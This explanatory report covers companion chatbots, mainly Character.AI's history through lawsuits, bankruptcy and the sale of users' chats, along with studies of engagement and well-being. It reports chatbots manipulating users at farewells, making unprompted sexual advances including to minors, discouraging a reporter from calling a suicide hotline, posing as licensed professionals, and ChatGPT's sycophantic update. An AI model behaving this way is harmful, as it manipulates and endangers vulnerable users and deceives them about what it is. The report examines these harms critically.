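The manipulative replies came after only four exchanges, so they seem to be part of how the apps normally behave rather than a response to a long relationship. De Freitas and colleagues write that some platforms "actively exploit" farewells, which implies a deliberate choice. But they also leave open whether the behaviour comes from optimisation, developers' instructions or further training, and whether the designers know about it. The study's evidence supports this more cautious account. Selection alone could produce such lines, as the example with four replies shows.

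Noé Campo's intent is clearer, because he set up Seewa AI's automatic "I miss you" emails himself. De Freitas told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that users signal what keeps them interested, and that an app "can adapt and continue to use whatever's most effective". That could happen with or without the developer's knowledge. But since the study came out in 2025, any of these companies could have repeated it on its own app within days, so ignorance has become a weaker excuse.

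### Whether engagement measures benefit

The conversation that helps a user most can score low on engagement. Ming Xuan, a young man in northern China, told Sixth Tone that a message from XiaoIce had stopped him from killing himself. By that account, he wrote one message and got one reply, so the conversation that helped him most would have had a CPS of about 1, far below the flirtatious conversations he had with XiaoIce later. A company could still argue that engagement is a fair measure of benefit, and some XiaoIce users would agree, because people often return to things that help them.

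*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned some people to talk to a companion chatbot and others to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Both groups averaged 6.6 days a week. They did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect on their relationships. The chatbot users felt more desire to connect with other people on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21. Participants were following instructions, so the trial can't show what happens when people choose how much to talk. It does show that people can use a companion chatbot steadily for three weeks without measurable benefit or harm.

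*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people that recorded daily time with a chatbot separately from loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. A company could measure the same things. Chai's tests measured none of those four outcomes, so they could not have shown whether a chatbot was helping its users or keeping them while making them lonelier.

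In a survey of Character.AI users, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that heavier chatbot use in general was associated with higher well-being. People who used chatbots for companionship, however, reported lower well-being, especially if they used them intensively. A company that measures only messages or minutes would count both groups as successes. But people with few friends were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, so their low well-being may have preceded their chatbot use.

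*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year to better establish whether companion use came before lower well-being. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers adjusted statistically for the dropouts, but participants chose whether to keep their companions. Those who did may already have been withdrawing from others for reasons the surveys didn't measure.

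## Character.AI from 2021 to 2024: from characters for every use to romance and role-play

The last two of those surveys followed users of Character.AI, which opened to the public without being intended for any particular use. Its founders wanted to build a general technology for conversation and see what people did with it. Many people chose role-play and romance, but the company refused to offer the explicit sexual content that Luka had sold.

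### What the founders said they were building

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked together at Google. (Julian De Freitas, who studied Replika and chatbots' farewells, is a different person.) Shazeer had helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. De Freitas had started a chatbot project, Meena, which Google renamed LaMDA but would not release. Shazeer later said in *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023) that large companies saw "too much brand risk" in launching anything fun. The two founded Character.AI in November 2021 and opened a public test version in September 2022.

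Character.AI's founders described its purpose broadly enough to cover almost anything. In a December 2022 blog post, quoted by Know Your Meme, Shazeer wrote that conversational AI could offer people "information, education, assistance, mentorship, support and social connection". Bello (2022), who worked on the company's models, promoted the post by describing an AI that was "always available to help you with anything". De Freitas's goal was to give every person a "deeply personalized, super intelligence to help them live their best lives", according to Metz (2023), in *One of the weirdest AI unicorns worth $1 billion*.

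According to Zender's *Character.AI* (2024), the early characters included travel planners, language tutors and coding instructors. The Decoder's *Unicorn startup Character.AI struggles with waifus and copyrights* adds that users then reshaped the founders' vision. But text adventure games were already among the most popular characters three weeks into the public test, when Tiku described the service in *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi* (2022). Users had also made chatbots of dead relatives and of Samantha, the AI assistant in *Her*. The company suggested entertainment and education as uses. Shazeer talked about the millions of people who felt lonely, while De Freitas was encouraging his mother to practise her English with a character.

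Shazeer also had a technical reason for leaving the purpose open. He wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He argued that developers who aim at one use are tempted to write special rules that don't help with anything else. If users could talk about whatever they liked, the company could improve the product only by making the whole model smarter. He thought AI friends were a good place to start because "It's just entertainment, it makes things up," whereas a company launching an AI doctor would have to be very careful about false information.

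In *Your AI Friends Have Awoken, with Noam Shazeer*, a 2023 episode of the podcast No Priors, Shazeer said the aim had always been to "let users decide what they think it's good for". It is hard to accuse a company with that aim of abandoning its stated purpose, but the company also has no particular use to test for safety. Andrew Przybylski, who studies human behaviour and technology at Oxford, told Futurism that it was "a real problem" if neither the users nor the people running the technology knew what the experience was supposed to be.

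### What people did with it

By July 2023, users had exchanged far more messages with some fictional characters than with Albert Einstein, according to figures that Metz reported.

| Character | Messages |
| --- | --- |
| Raiden Shogun and Ei, from the game *Genshin Impact* | Nearly 133 million |
| Mario, the video game plumber | 36 million |
| Psychologist | 30 million |
| Albert Einstein | 1.6 million |

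These are examples rather than a ranking. Message counts favour characters whose conversations have no natural end, but that alone can't explain an 83-fold difference between the first character and the last. The Psychologist's popularity also shows that people weren't only playing. It opened by asking what had brought the user there, below a notice on every chat that everything characters say is made up.

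In April 2023 Shazeer told the No Priors podcast that role-playing games were big, and that many people used the service because they were "lonely or troubled and need someone to talk to". He mentioned users who had made a video game character their therapist, and called using characters for emotional support and relationships "terrific".

Romance was common too, though the company has published no count of it. The Decoder reported in 2023 that a large portion of users came for romantic role-play. One character, "best friend", eventually reached 250 million chats, according to TBPN Digest's *Character AI's dark side* (2025), and its profile described a boy with a secret crush on the user. Futurism found many complaints on the service's Reddit forum about characters that made unprompted advances, including one from a user who said it happened during a breakdown. Replika users had made the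 same complaint when its owner was selling romance, but Character.AI sold none, so chatbots can make unwanted advances even when the company doesn't charge for romance.

The company's best-known statistic was that users spent two hours a day on the service. Shazeer said this was the average for people who had sent a message that day. In October 2023, according to Zender, the service had 30 million monthly users, of whom 3.5 million a day chatted for an average of two hours. Averaged over all monthly users, that is about 14 minutes a day each. The service therefore had a large casual audience and a much smaller group who used it very heavily. Shazeer called the two hours "a great metric that people are finding some sort of value", but admitted that the value was hard to pin down.

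### The filter and the petitions

Character.AI's terms of service banned pornography. According to the fan encyclopedia Fanlore, the company added an output filter for sexual content shortly after launch. Before then, the model could presumably write sexual scenes despite the ban. This may explain why some reports say Character.AI removed pornographic content while the company says it never supported any.

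Users objected to the filter at once. In January 2023 the company replied on Reddit that pornographic content "will not be supported at any point in the future", but promised a broader range of characters, including villains who would not always be polite, according to PiunikaWeb (2023). A petition to make the filter optional passed 20,000 signatures in about three months. Shazeer found a protester outside his home with the message "Free the waifus", a term for female characters in erotic manga and anime. Users were still starting petitions in November 2023, including *Remove NSFW Filters from Character.AI* (2023), which called the filter a limit on creative freedom.

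According to Fanlore, many users blamed the filter not only for blocking sex scenes but also for making conversations less coherent the longer they went on. The model's short memory is a likelier cause of the incoherence. Shazeer said in September 2023 that the model could take in only a few thousand tokens at a time, so "your lifelong friend remembers what happened for the last half hour".

Both Character.AI and Luka angered users by blocking sexual content, but Luka had advertised and charged for it before blocking it. Character.AI had not offered explicit role-play or charged for it, so its users could not say that the company had broken a promise.

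Character.AI's refusal to offer an unfiltered version probably cost it money, since some users said they would pay for one. PiunikaWeb predicted that the company would sell one once it introduced subscriptions, but it did not do so in these years. The company also had commercial reasons to refuse. It was about to raise money from large investment funds and release a phone app, and both funds and app stores tend to avoid pornography.

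The filter blocked explicit scenes unless users worked around it, but it allowed romance. A character could still act jealous, confess its love and ask the user to stay, so the filter did little to limit emotional attachment.

### A billion-dollar company with very little income

In March 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million investment that valued Character.AI, which had no revenue, at $1 billion. Wang, who joined the company's board, explained the firm's reasons in *Investing in Character.AI* (2023). She described the company's goal almost exactly as De Freitas had, but with "superintelligent AI companions" in place of his "super intelligence". Two months after the company had ruled out pornography, she listed "both platonic and romantic relationships" among the possible uses of such companions, along with education, coaching and mental health.

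Wang also valued the conversations as training data. She wrote that users' interactions were already going back into the model, and that companies that could feed engagement into their models this way would be among the biggest winners. By this reasoning, a user who talks for two hours is valuable even if they never pay.

Character.AI introduced a paid tier, c.ai+, in May 2023 at about $10 a month. Subscribers got faster replies and could skip the queue when the servers were full. Luka had put the romantic relationship behind its paywall, whereas Character.AI charged for computing capacity and gave every user the same characters. Character.AI therefore had less reason to push users towards any particular kind of relationship, but it also had less to sell.

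Zender reports that subscriptions brought in an estimated $16.7 million a year by 2024. At $9.99 a month, that is about 139,000 subscribers, or 2.3% of the six million people who used the service each day that July. By then, the company had cut the cost of serving its models by a factor of 33, to less than one cent per hour of conversation. If six million people each talked for two hours a day, serving them at one cent per hour would cost $120,000 a day, or about $44 million a year. Even at half a cent, this would exceed the subscription income, before the company paid its staff or trained a new model.

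The users' ages made this harder to fix. The service accepted anyone aged 13 or over, or 16 in the European Union, and in August 2024 just over half its users were between 18 and 24. Appfigures' *How Big is Character AI* estimates that monthly downloads rose from about 1.1 million in the first half of 2024 to more than 4 million in the summer, then fell when school started. Dominic Perella, who became interim chief executive that August, also attributed a slowdown in user growth partly to the new school year, in September messages to staff seen by The Information. Teenagers have plenty of time to talk but often have no bank card of their own. The company had also said in 2023 that it had no plans for advertising, which left it few ways to earn money from them.

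### The Google licence of August 2024

On 2 August 2024, Character.AI announced that Google would license its technology and that both founders would return to Google. According to Fortune (2024), The Information had reported earlier that week that Elon Musk's company xAI was considering acquiring Character.AI, so Google may have had competition for the deal.

Google's deal with Character.AI was worth $2.7 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Zender says that the licence was non-exclusive and that the deal let investors sell their shares at a price that valued the company at $2.5 billion. That was two and a half times what the shares had been worth 17 months earlier. According to TBPN Digest, the deal left the company owned by its employees, with about $100 million in cash. If the $2.7 billion and $100 million figures are right, at most about 4% of Google's money stayed in the company.

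About 30 employees left with the founders, roughly a sixth of the staff. James Groenevelds, an engineer who stayed, later said in a talk that Google had hired "like, 32 researchers" and with them "the entire pre-training team". Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, when the model learns from enormous amounts of text. Shazeer went on to help lead Gemini, Google's main AI model.

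In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), the company said its goal of "personalized superintelligence" had required it to build everything itself. Many more ready-made models were now available, it said, so it would make greater use of other companies' models alongside its own. Perella told the Financial Times more bluntly that the company had largely given up competing with better-funded firms to build large models, according to Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal*. The model it was serving in September 2023 had cost only about $2 million in computing to train, and Shazeer had wanted to build something much bigger.

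The founders had justified the chat product partly as a way to reach general intelligence. After August 2024, the people pursuing that goal were at Google, and Character.AI still had the chat product, its mostly young users and the cost of answering them.

### The warnings and the home page

The Information reported in early 2025 that there had been a "stark warning on safety" before the Google deal and that employees had worried about how the products were affecting children. According to Futurism, which cites The Information, Google itself threatened to remove Character.AI from its app store unless the company dealt with its sexualised content. Futurism dates the threat to 2023, but its dates may be a year out, because it also places the back-to-school slowdown in 2023, before Perella was in charge. TBPN Digest dates the threat to the beginning of 2024. On either date, Google knew about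 the sexualised content months before it paid for the technology.

The evidence about the home page is weaker. TBPN Digest, a second-hand summary, says that Character.AI temporarily took romantic characters off its home page before the deal and was recommending sexually charged ones again by October 2024. By January, it says, new users were seeing characters called "Grandma Vanessa" and "Adopted Older Sister". It also says the company would have lost about 80% of its users if it had met Google's demands, but doesn't say who made this estimate or how.

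In 2025, Futurism reporters logged in with an account registered to a minor, and the home page suggested a character called "Step sis", which made explicit sexual advances without any prompting. This independently confirms that such recommendations existed after the deal, but not that the company had removed them before it.

In 2024, users told 404 Media that their characters had stopped responding to romantic role-play and had become curt (*No Bot is Themselves Anymore*). This related complaint is consistent with an attempt to reduce romance, but Character.AI denied making "major changes". The company did not reply to Futurism's questions, and TBPN Digest includes no response from it about the home page. Asked about its own role, Google said that the two companies were "completely separate" and that it had never helped to design or manage Character.AI's models.

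If the account of the home page is right, it matters more than the characters' popularity, because users made most of the characters but the company chose which ones to show newcomers. The company may have held the romantic characters back to satisfy Google's app store, to look respectable during negotiations, or both. They returned shortly after growth slowed, which suggests a commercial motive but doesn't prove one, because an automatic ranking by popularity would also have brought them back as soon as the company stopped holding them back.

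### Was entertainment a new purpose?

By 2026, AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* was presenting Character.AI under a heading that mentioned neither tutors nor superintelligence. Entertainment was already a purpose in October 2022, when De Freitas compared the notice above each chat to a film's disclaimer, saying that the audience knows it is watching entertainment. A year later, Shazeer said the company was competing with the $2 trillion entertainment industry. After the Google deal, the company gave up its larger ambition and kept the use that already dominated.

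Shazeer also had an unusually broad idea of entertainment. He described it as "imaginary friends that don't know you exist", which made a companion chatbot an imaginary friend that answers. He compared chatbots to comic books, asking what standard people hold a comic book to. The comparison works for a spaceship adventure, but a comic book doesn't ask a troubled reader what brings them here today, or make advances the reader has already refused. The parents who began suing the company in October 2024 objected to conversations of this more personal kind.

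The move towards romance looks more like a change of purpose. The founders had not listed romance among their aims, and much of it came from users. But the company trained its model on their conversations, and a model trained on role-play tends to get better at it, which attracts more people who want it. Character.AI could move towards romance in this way without announcing it, charging for it or even deciding to do it, until it had to choose what to put on the home page.

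## Character.AI from 2024 to 2026: lawsuits, restrictions, advertising and bankruptcy

Megan Garcia of Florida brought the first of these lawsuits in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide earlier that year at 14, after months of intimate conversations with characters on the service. Over the next two years, Character.AI closed its main feature to under-18s, added advertising and replaced models that its users liked. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and had chosen a buyer for the app by early December.

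| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues |
| Mid-2025 | Adverts appear in the app |
| 29 October 2025 | The company announces the end of open-ended chat for under-18s |
| 24 November 2025 | The restriction takes effect |
| January 2026 | The company settles several families' lawsuits; Kentucky sues |
| Early 2026 | In-app purchases begin |
| Spring 2026 | New models, usage limits and age checks anger users |
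| 12 October 2026 | The company files for bankruptcy |
| 1 December 2026 | Auction |
| 7 and 8 December 2026 | Court hearing on the sale |

### The lawsuits

Garcia also sued Shazeer, De Freitas and Google. She argued that the conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and caused her son's breakdown and death (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*). CBS News reports that other families sued over teenagers who had died by suicide or harmed themselves. Shortly after Garcia's suit, Futurism found many characters devoted to suicide. Their profiles often advertised skill in preventing it, but the characters drew users into role-play that romanticised it. One tried to talk a reporter out of contacting a suicide hotline.

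The company settled several of the families' cases in January 2026, so no court decided whether the conversations had caused the deaths. Causation would have been hard to prove, since a teenager may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. The hotline exchange is simpler evidence of a fault in the product, because a reply that discourages someone from seeking help is wrong whatever the user's history.

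Kentucky's lawsuit, filed on 8 January 2026, is more directly about purpose. In the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state accuses the company and both founders of unfair and deceptive practices. It says they marketed the chatbot as a harmless product for interactive entertainment, with which people could "connect, learn, and tell stories", while the characters encouraged suicide and exposed children to sexual content. Kentucky's case rests on a separate promise that the product was safe, so it doesn't depend on which uses the founders intended.

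The state also quotes a podcast from January 2023 in which Shazeer said the most fun part was to "throw something out there and let people use it however they want". The state's argument that the founders knew of the dangers is weaker. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly that LaMDA, the chatbot Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on, was sentient. Kentucky says the founders left Google after this episode, but they had started Character.AI seven months before it. Still, the episode came three months before they opened the service to the public. It showed that a chatbot could persuade an adult engineer that it had feelings, which gave the founders good reason to find out how one would affect a lonely teenager.

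Pennsylvania had also sued by spring 2026, because characters on the service had claimed to be licensed medical professionals. Its complaint is narrower than Kentucky's and may be easier to prove, since a court can check whether a character claimed to be licensed without deciding how the conversation affected anyone.

### The end of open-ended chat for under-18s

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that from 24 November it would no longer let anyone under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. Under-18s could still use other features, including a new one, Stories, in which the user chooses a scenario and the characters act it out among themselves. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes a statement in which the company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were more conservative in many respects than those of its peers.

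Removing open-ended chat was the largest change of purpose in Character.AI's history, at least for its younger users. Teenagers could direct a story but couldn't have a lasting relationship with a character, so the product was no longer meant to be their companion. The company made the change a year after Garcia sued and while other families' cases were pending, so legal and regulatory pressure was probably the main reason. Money is unlikely to have been the main reason, although the effect on the company's finances is unclear. Few teenagers can pay for a subscription and answering their messages costs money, but they also see adverts.

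Luka had removed one kind of conversation for all users without warning, while Character.AI gave teenagers 26 days' notice before removing nearly every kind for them. Researchers later recommended that Luka give notice, among other measures, but nobody seems to have studied whether it made the loss easier for Character.AI's teenage users.

Kentucky alleges that, despite the restriction, children could still reach open-ended chat in January 2026 by entering a false date of birth, and that Stories included explicit and romantic scenarios. The company said that it had systems for checking ages, and it added stricter checks in the following months, so the allegation about false birth dates may soon have been out of date. State attorneys general say that more than 2.1 million of the company's 21 million American accounts belonged to registered minors. The real share was probably higher, since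 teenagers who wanted to keep chatting had a reason to claim to be adults.

### Adverts, limits and PipSqueak 2

Character.AI said in 2023 that it had no plans for advertising. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, later told the bankruptcy court that it had introduced adverts in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). By spring 2026 the company was also tightening the limits on free use. The adverts probably didn't cover the cost of serving its heaviest users, since the company would otherwise have had little reason to tighten those limits.

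404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes the limits along with several other changes that users disliked. The company had replaced several popular models with a set called PipSqueak 2. It had also filled the app with adverts, added content filters and intrusive age checks, and begun heavily promoting a feature that animates a character on video. These changes didn't all have the same cause.

| Change | Most likely reason | Strength of the evidence |
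| --- | --- | --- |
| Adverts and in-app purchases | Revenue | Strong, since they bring in money directly |
| Limits on free use | Inference cost | Strong, since every message costs money |
| PipSqueak 2 replaces older models | Inference cost | Moderate: Adams said the company had cut costs by adapting openly available models, but the reports of his declaration don't name PipSqueak 2 |
| Age checks and new filters | Lawsuits and regulators | Strong for the age checks, moderate for the filters |
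| Promotion of video | Revenue or a move towards entertainment | Weak: video usually costs more to generate than text, so saving money is an unlikely reason |

Users protested largely on the company's own Reddit forum, which its staff help to moderate. Employees had opened a thread there for feedback on PipSqueak 2, and it drew 1,000 comments, almost all negative. The top comment was that the model was "way over dramatic". One user told 404 Media that it felt "lobotomized" and tended to narrate actions without taking much part in the dialogue. One popular post on the main forum was titled "I'm no longer addicted, I guess," and users started separate forums to organise resistance or look for alternatives.

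Replika's users had used the same word, "lobotomized", in 2023, but many of them were mourning a particular partner, while most of the comments that 404 Media quotes are complaints that the product had become worse. This fits the way people used Character.AI, where someone might talk to dozens of characters. Still, a handful of quotations can't establish what most users felt or how many left. People who liked PipSqueak 2, or didn't notice it, had little reason to join a thread of complaints.

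Kuyda had concluded from the revolts by Replika's users that a company should keep its old models running for the people attached to them. This would have been expensive for Character.AI, which had millions of daily users and was trying to reduce its computing bill. Running several models side by side usually uses hardware less efficiently than running one. People who talk for hours also notice a change of model soonest, so the users who valued the old models most may have been the most expensive to serve.

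### The gap between costs and revenue

Adams wrote in his declaration that "at all times, Character has struggled with profitability". 404 Media reported the figures that he gave, and Bot Mutiny lists them. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, $10 million a month in 2025 and $56.1 million in the first eight months of 2026, which is about $7 million a month. Subscriptions brought in $2.8 million in their best month and sometimes less than $1 million. Revenue from all sources, including adverts, peaked at $5.3 million. (PYMNTS reports that monthly revenue exceeded $5.3 million, which conflicts with its being the peak.)

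The reports don't give revenue for each year, but the peak sets a lower limit on the gap.

| Period | Computing per month | Highest revenue in any month | Gap, at the very least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $13.8 million | $5.3 million | $8.5 million |
| 2025 | $10.0 million | $5.3 million | $4.7 million |
| January to August 2026 | $7.0 million | $5.3 million | $1.7 million |

So even in its best month, the company didn't earn enough to pay the average monthly computing bill from any of these periods, let alone salaries. The actual shortfall in 2024 was probably at least $11 million a month, because the company had no adverts then and subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month.

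Salaries and benefits added $19.7 million in the first eight months of 2026, or about $2.5 million a month, bringing the monthly cost of computing and staff to $9.5 million. To cover that from subscriptions alone, the company would have needed about 950,000 subscribers at $9.99 a month, ignoring the app stores' commission. Its best month was equivalent to about 280,000 subscribers. Kentucky put monthly users at more than 20 million, so at most 1.4% of them were paying, and the company needed nearly 5%. Fewer than 5% of users pay across companion apps as a category, so Character.AI would have had to match its best competitors to break even.

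#### Computing

Inference, the computing used to answer users, was only part of the computing bill. At the hourly cost of conversation that the company gave in 2024, inference would have cost at most about $44 million a year, but the computing bill for 2024 was about $166 million. Training probably accounts for much of the difference, since the company was building its own large models until its founders left for Google that August. If so, part of the early loss came from pursuing general intelligence rather than from answering users. By 2026 the company was adapting other developers' models and using cheaper hardware, so most of the remaining $7 million a month probably went to inference.

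Character.AI's average monthly spending on computing fell by almost half in two years, and the company also cut staff. But in August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it described as an improvement.

#### Litigation and regulation

The company blamed legal and regulatory problems as well as its computing costs. In its blog post *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In a court application the next day, it put high costs first, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Both descriptions may be accurate, but the court version fits the figures better.

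Suppose the company had matched its record revenue every month in 2026 and spent nothing at all on lawyers. It would still have lost $4.2 million a month on computing and staff. If its costs in August were close to the year's average, everything else, including legal fees, marketing and rent, came to no more than about $4.8 million that month, and to less if revenue was below its record. This agrees with Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, who reports that the company itself considered the business unsustainable even without its legal costs. (The monthly loss may leave out one-off payments such as settlements.)

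The lawsuits may have done more harm by putting off investors. A company with losses like these needs outside funding to survive, and few investors want to pay for a business that may owe damages to dozens of families or states. Koebler argues that other AI companies have similar costs but can keep raising money or subsidise AI from an advertising business. Character.AI had raised its $150 million in 2023, before any of the lawsuits. Many employees also left because, according to the company, they "began questioning Character's long-term viability".

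Regulation probably reduced the company's income more than it raised its expenses. Age checks drive away adults who don't want to hand over identification as well as children who can't pass, and closing the main feature to minors leaves fewer people to see adverts. The company has published no estimate of either effect, so inference cost is the best-documented cause of the bankruptcy. Litigation contributed, perhaps mainly by making the losses harder to finance. The share due to regulation can't be worked out from the published figures.

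PYMNTS reports that companion apps earned more than 12 times as much on phones in the first quarter of 2026 as in the same quarter of 2023, so weak demand for companions in general doesn't explain the failure.

### Two buyers

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or looks for a buyer. The app stayed open and subscribers kept paying, but the company warned that it would close the service if nobody made a suitable offer.

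Disney had already offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology and for some of its legal claims against others, but it did not bid for the chat service. It also plans to hire most of the staff, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. A year earlier, Disney had demanded that Character.AI remove Disney characters because it said some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative and harmful to children. Disney's offer resembles the 2024 deal in which Google hired the founders and licensed technology but did not take over the chat product.

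The buyer for the rest appeared a month later. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed in Delaware on 13 November, and the next day Character.AI chose its $10 million offer as the "stalking horse" bid, the opening bid that sets a minimum for the auction. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) lists the app, the AI models and the company's accounts with advertising networks among the assets. The company tried to keep the buyer's backers secret, but the judge, Brendan Shannon, required it to disclose them before he would approve the buyer as the opening bidder. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

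The auction on 1 December raised the price. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company valued Smirks and Pangs' winning bid at more than $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Another firm, Immersive Holdings, may buy the platform if the sale falls through. As of 5 December the court had not approved either deal, and the company expected to complete both around 31 December.

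Disney's licence and the winning bid together total about $52 million, or roughly 2% of the company's value at the time of the Google deal. The low price makes sense given the product's losses. The cash that Smirks and Pangs offered would cover about three months of losses at the August rate.

### Chats for sale

A companion's records are unusually sensitive because users tell it things they might not tell anyone else. The characters encouraged this. Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that when two consumer groups tested the service, a character posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared "stays just between you and me". According to the attorneys general, the sale also covered users' profiles, internet addresses, and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged.

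Two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia intervened with a notice to the court. It raised concerns about child safety, age checks, privacy and chatbots that pose as doctors, and set nine conditions for any buyer. They had little success at first. The company's standard contract for bidders, filed on 5 November, included none of the nine, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The contract also stated that investigations by attorneys general would not count as a serious problem with the business, so a buyer couldn't withdraw because of them.

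Later that month, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the terms of the sale to Smirks and Pangs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), they objected that the buyer could ignore both Character.AI's privacy policy and users' deletion requests, and could pass the chats to another company without telling users or the court. At a minimum, the states wanted the sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data and to include conditions that protect users.

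The company has since met the first part of that demand, announcing on 2 December that it would not transfer under-18s' accounts or any associated data. That leaves nearly 19 million American accounts. But the company can exclude only the minors it knows about, so the chats of a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 might still go to the buyer unless the age checks had identified the user as a minor.

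Removing accounts also doesn't remove what the models learned from them. Character.AI had trained its models on users' conversations for years, and Smirks and Pangs is buying those models. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the models were built, because they may derive from data the company had no right to collect. The objection is serious, but acting on it could destroy the product. Nobody knows how to reliably remove one group's conversations from a trained model without retraining it, and the company was running out of money even to operate the service.

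#### Was it a sale of data?

In its announcement, the company denied that it was selling "user data to a data buyer". It said that Smirks and Pangs would continue to run the platform, and that users' information was moving so that they could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. This explanation is reasonable, because a companion that has lost its memory of the user is hardly the same companion, and studies of Replika suggest that some users would mourn the loss. Selling the app without the chats would protect users' privacy but end many of their relationships with their companions.

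But the company's explanation covers why the data is being transferred, while the states objected mainly to what the buyer could do with it afterwards. A buyer could run the app and also use the chats to target adverts or train other products. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general warning that the buyer might resell the data, which the company's denial doesn't address.

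The states also said the sale broke a promise in the privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*). Bankruptcy law provides for a privacy ombudsman in such cases, and the U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, said the court needed one before any sale of customer data. Bot Mutiny points out that this safeguard applies only if a company promised not to transfer its users' data, and that Character.AI's policy provided for such transfers. A lawyer can distinguish between selling data and transferring it with a business, but few users would have read the policy that way, especially those whose therapist character had promised them secrecy.

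### What binds the new owner

The signed contract with Smirks and Pangs does little to hold the service to any purpose. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, describes the version of 16 November, in which Character.AI makes promises about users' consent, age checks, minors and its dealings with the states. These promises all expire when the sale closes, and the buyer commits to no privacy or safety rules after that date. The contract also requires a court order that frees the buyer from liability for users' earlier conversations and imposes no duties that the buyer hasn't accepted.

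The states have asked the judge to impose conditions, and he still could. But that contract would then allow the buyer to refuse to complete the purchase, so the court would have to weigh protections for users against the risk that the service would close and creditors would receive less. The buyer's position is somewhat weaker because there is a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, unless Immersive would object to the same conditions.

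Public statements offer weaker protection. Smirks and Pangs is "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of Character.AI, according to the announcement of 2 December. If the buyer broke that commitment, a state might use the statement as evidence of deception, much as Kentucky has used the old company's marketing. The buyer can avoid this by describing the product differently from the start. New state laws on chatbots, several of which take effect on 1 January 2027, will apply regardless of who owns the service.

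Character.AI's old purpose is also unclear. Its founders wanted users to decide what it was for, and the company called itself an "entertainment platform" in its bankruptcy filings. A new owner could make the characters more romantic, more persistent or more expensive and still fit either description. It could also drop the ban on pornography, which the founders had defended against petitions, because the reported contract terms don't require it to keep the filter.

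The people who know how the service works may not be there to object. Disney plans to hire most of them, and Smirks and Pangs has to hire only the company's top lawyer, according to the attorneys general. New employees can read a filter's settings but may not know which incident led to them.

Smirks and Pangs will face much the same financial problem as the previous owner. Its losses should be lower because it has a smaller staff and no liability for past conversations. But at the 2026 average, the monthly computing bill alone would be $1.7 million more than the service has ever earned in a month. The company will have to spend less on each conversation, earn more from each user or attract many more people who pay. The previous owner tried the first two with a cheaper model, usage limits and adverts, and users revolted. The obvious things it never sold are romance and sexual content, which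 Replika's history suggests some users would pay for.

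## ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI: general assistants that took on companion roles

Three much larger companies brought romance or emotional attachment into products they had presented as general assistants. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on users' approval, withdrew a model that some users loved, and planned to let adults use the chatbot for erotica. xAI added a flirtatious character to Grok and charged for it. Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to talk romantically with children. All three had other ways to earn or raise money, so none depended on companionship as Replika's owner did.

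### The flattering update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT. OpenAI intended it to help them "explore ideas, make decisions, or envision possibilities", according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The default model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. On 24 and 25 April OpenAI rolled out an updated version that turned out to be sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. As well as flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

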